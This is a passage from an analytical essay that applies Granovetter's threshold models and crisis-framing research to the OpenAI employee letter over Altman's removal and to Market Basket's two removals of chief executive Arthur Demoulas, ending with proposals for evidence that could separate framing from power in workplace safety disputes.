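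The letter itself created much of the danger they described. Each new signature made it more likely that most employees would leave OpenAI if the directors stayed, which gave the next person a stronger reason to sign, regardless of their opinion of Altman.

### How a threat to leave spreads

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, described mathematically how such a process can grow or die out. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before she joins them, the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her. For example, he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured teachers, because being one of a few strikers is more dangerous for them.

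His main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks the window, but the riot ends there because nobody else will join a riot of one.

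Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose thresholds are no higher than x. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the altered crowd, 1 percent have joined and only 1 percent have thresholds of 1 percent or lower, so no one else joins.

The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Granovetter therefore warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does. OpenAI's letter eventually collected 745 signatures from about 770 employees, but this doesn't mean 97 percent of the staff held the same opinion of the directors.

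An early explanation could have helped the directors by raising employees' thresholds, meaning the number of signatures each needed to see before signing. Suppose that 100 employees each have a different threshold from 0 to 99, and that on Friday evening the directors publish two dated examples of Altman misleading them. The ten employees with thresholds from 10 to 19 are still willing to sign, but each now wants to see ten more signatures first. The letter stalls at ten signatures because everyone else is waiting for at least 20.

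If the examples instead persuade the 30 most reluctant employees never to sign, the letter still collects 70 signatures. The directors would have gained far more by making ten eager employees hesitate than by winning over 30 cautious ones. They would also have had to act quickly, because nobody in this simple model withdraws a signature.

Money can also shift thresholds. If the letter has stalled at ten signatures and Microsoft then offers everyone a job, signing becomes less risky. Suppose each employee is now willing to sign after ten fewer signatures. The ten who had hesitated return to their old thresholds, and all 100 employees end up signing. A good explanation on Friday could therefore have worked only until Microsoft made its offer.

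These figures illustrate the mechanism and don't come from a model fitted to OpenAI. Nobody has measured the employees' thresholds, and Granovetter acknowledged that thresholds are hard to measure before people act. The order in which people signed would be only a rough guide, since someone may have signed late because she was asleep.

The model also makes these processes look more fragile than they probably are. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behavior can make the outcome less sensitive to one missing threshold. A few people who sign on impulse could fill the gap that stopped the letter at ten.

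Friendship also changes the result. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man will join once half of a crowd of 100 has joined, but only 48 have. He has 20 friends there, 15 of whom have joined. If he counts each friend twice, he sees 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. At a company where close colleagues sit together, a letter could spread through one team while hardly anyone on the next team signs it.

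### The same chief executive, removed twice

The directors of Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain with about 90 stores and more than 30,000 employees, removed chief executive Arthur T. Demoulas twice, in 2014 and 2025, which allows an unusual comparison. Neither removal had anything to do with safety. Laster (2026) recounted both in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, his decision in the lawsuit over the second.

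In June 2014 a shareholder in the Demoulas family switched sides, which allowed a rival branch to take control of the board and fire Demoulas as chief executive. The directors said he had failed to provide information or meet with them when they asked. Most employees walked out, customers boycotted the stores, and many suppliers stopped filling orders. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. In August, Demoulas and his three sisters agreed to buy out the rival branch for $1.6 billion, and he returned as chief executive.

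Over the next decade Demoulas fell out with his sisters, who gradually replaced his allies on the board. In August 2024 three outside directors persuaded the board to give him a written list of demands, such as providing budgets and letting other managers present to the board. He made little progress on them. The directors then sounded out a possible interim chief executive. They also asked a retired manager whether removing Demoulas would cause a walkout, and the manager doubted it.

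In the spring of 2025 the directors heard rumors that Demoulas's lieutenants were preparing a walkout anyway, so they hired lawyers and three public relations firms. On 28 May they suspended Demoulas and his main allies with pay, and told the press that day about "credible allegations" of a planned walkout. Their law firm investigated and reported against him on 2 September. Mediation failed, and the directors fired him a week after the report.

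| | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A new majority fired him soon after taking control | Nine months of written demands, then lawyers, publicists and a possible replacement |
| Explanation | He had withheld information from the board | The same complaint, with allegations of a planned walkout and a law firm's report |
| Ownership | A rival branch of the family had just gained a majority | His sisters held about 60 percent of the shares and backed the directors |
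| Response | Walkout and boycott | A publicity campaign and calls for a boycott, but no recorded walkout |
| Result | He returned within months | He stayed out, and a court upheld his removal |

In 2025, Demoulas's publicists ran a campaign that mocked the directors and posted their contact details, and strangers sent the directors death threats. Two of the suspended managers visited more than 25 company sites to press employees to support Demoulas. Laster nevertheless found that the company had performed well since Demoulas's departure.

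The complaint about withheld information was much the same both times, so it alone can't explain the different responses. The later directors prepared and explained themselves better, as research on fair procedures would recommend. But they also suspended the people most able to organize a walkout, who in Granovetter's terms probably had the lowest thresholds. They did these things together, so nobody can tell which worked. The retired manager's prediction also suggests that, even before the directors acted, staff may have been less willing to walk out than in 2014.

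Ownership is probably the largest difference. In 2014 employees could win by making the company nearly worthless to the rival branch, because Demoulas and his sisters were ready to buy that branch out. In 2025 he owned about 28 percent, and the sisters who had helped him buy the company now backed his opponents. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Grocery Chain CEO Loses Fight With Sisters Over Ouster* (2026) also notes that they supported removing him. OpenAI's directors had no comparable owners supporting them.

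Better evidence doesn't explain why Market Basket's directors succeeded where OpenAI's failed. One Market Basket director admitted he had no way to judge the rumors of a walkout and hadn't tried to verify them. Another told a newspaper about a damaging remark Demoulas had supposedly made, but couldn't remember who had told him about it. But the directors suspended Demoulas and investigated before firing him, whereas OpenAI's directors fired Altman first.

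Laster ruled for the directors on 20 April 2026. By the trial, nobody disputed their legal power to fire Demoulas, so he had to prove they had acted in bad faith. Delaware courts presume that directors act honestly and on an informed basis, and ask only whether their decision was rational. Laster wrote that "only time will tell" whether the firing would turn out well.

*There’s Only One Boss* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that "good process is often outcome-determinative". That may be true in court, and OpenAI's directors might have won a lawsuit over their authority, since WilmerHale found that they had acted within their discretion. But employees could still have left even if the directors had won.

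### Framing contests after public crises

*Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) examines 15 cases in which governments and their critics fought over the meaning of a public crisis. In this account, each side tries to escape blame, gain political strength and defend the policies it favors. Interests therefore drive the contest, but people pursue them by offering rival versions of what happened. The paper separates the effects on politicians from the effects on policy. That distinction also fits the case of Beiermeister, who lost her job at OpenAI before the company shelved the product she opposed.

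They considered timing and official inquiries, among other factors. A minister can blame a failed flood barrier on her predecessor if she took office last month, but not if she has held the post for ten years. An inquiry can settle which version of events people treat as official, so both sides have reason to care who runs it.

At OpenAI and Market Basket, the winning side chose the investigators. OpenAI's new board hired WilmerHale after Altman returned, and Market Basket's directors used a firm that was already representing them. The investigators may have been fair in both cases, but the sequence fits the skeptic's view that power settles the dispute and the official explanation comes afterward.

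The study covered fifteen cases, too few to separate the many things that could decide a politician's fate, and it was meant to lay the foundations for a theory rather than test one. It also covered only crises that had already provoked a fight, so it can't show how often people accept the first explanation they hear. Governments answer to voters and parliaments, while a company's managers mostly answer to a board.

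More recent research casts doubt on how closely frames follow events. MILAB's *New publication on illiberal policy frames and crisis narratives* (2025) describes a study of politicians in Austria, Germany, Hungary and the United States. Their use of illiberal frames about migration and COVID-19 did not closely track the number of asylum seekers or deaths, which suggests they were repeating a constant message more than responding opportunistically to a crisis. An executive who calls every safety review an overreaction may also be repeating a constant message more than responding to events.

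### The cases nobody hears about

Outsiders learn most about safety interventions that ended in disaster, a public quarrel or a lawsuit. Without Musk's suit, Campbell would probably never have explained under oath why she signed. When a manager postpones a release for two weeks and her colleagues agree, outsiders usually don't hear about it.

Suppose companies carry out 100 safety interventions in a year. Colleagues accept 90 without dispute, and the other 10 become public disputes, six of which end in a reversal. Someone who studies only the public disputes will conclude that 60 percent of interventions fail, when the true figure is 6 percent.

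This selection could make either framing or power look more important than it is. In the 90 quiet cases, people may have shared a frame, as the CommCorp managers did in the one decision they didn't fight over, or they may have kept quiet because their boss would overrule them. Some warnings never become interventions because an employee works out who would oppose her and drops the matter. Power may matter most in those cases, which leave the fewest records.

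### Evidence that would separate framing from power

OpenAI could test the money explanation by comparing when each employee signed the letter with how many shares that person held. If people with more to gain from the share sale signed sooner than colleagues on the same team, that would support it. If new employees with nothing to sell signed just as quickly, money could not be the only reason people signed, although the new employees might have been following their friends. The 25 or so people who never signed would also be worth interviewing.

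Messages sent at OpenAI that weekend would be better evidence than testimony given years later. Vaughan relied on NASA's own records when she disputed the view that managers had knowingly traded safety for the schedule. If support for OpenAI's directors fell sharply after Lightcap's Saturday memo, that would point toward framing, because Microsoft had not yet offered anyone a job. But it would still be ambiguous, because the memo also told employees that a senior manager wasn't defending the decision.

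Before any real dispute, a company could survey employees about how they would respond to the dismissal of an imaginary chief executive, randomly varying the explanation given and the effect on their shares. Suppose that including examples with dates in the explanation raises support for the dismissal from 20 to 50 out of 100 when the shares lose value, and from 60 to 70 when they don't. Both money and the explanation would then matter, and the explanation would matter more to employees who were losing money. However, survey answers are only a rough guide to whether people would quit.

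A register of every proposed pause or delay would help with the missing cases. Before anyone knew the outcome, employees would record the proposal, the reasons for it and who stood to lose from it. They would keep the entry even if they withdrew the proposal. Outside evaluators who already work inside the companies could check that nobody had removed awkward entries.

The most useful disputes are those in which people support something that doesn't serve their own interests. For example, Google and OpenAI employees signed in support of Anthropic over military AI, even though Anthropic competes with their employers and those employers stood to gain from Pentagon contracts. Money can hardly explain their support, but both companies took the contracts anyway, so in that case a frame could win employees' support without changing what their employers did.
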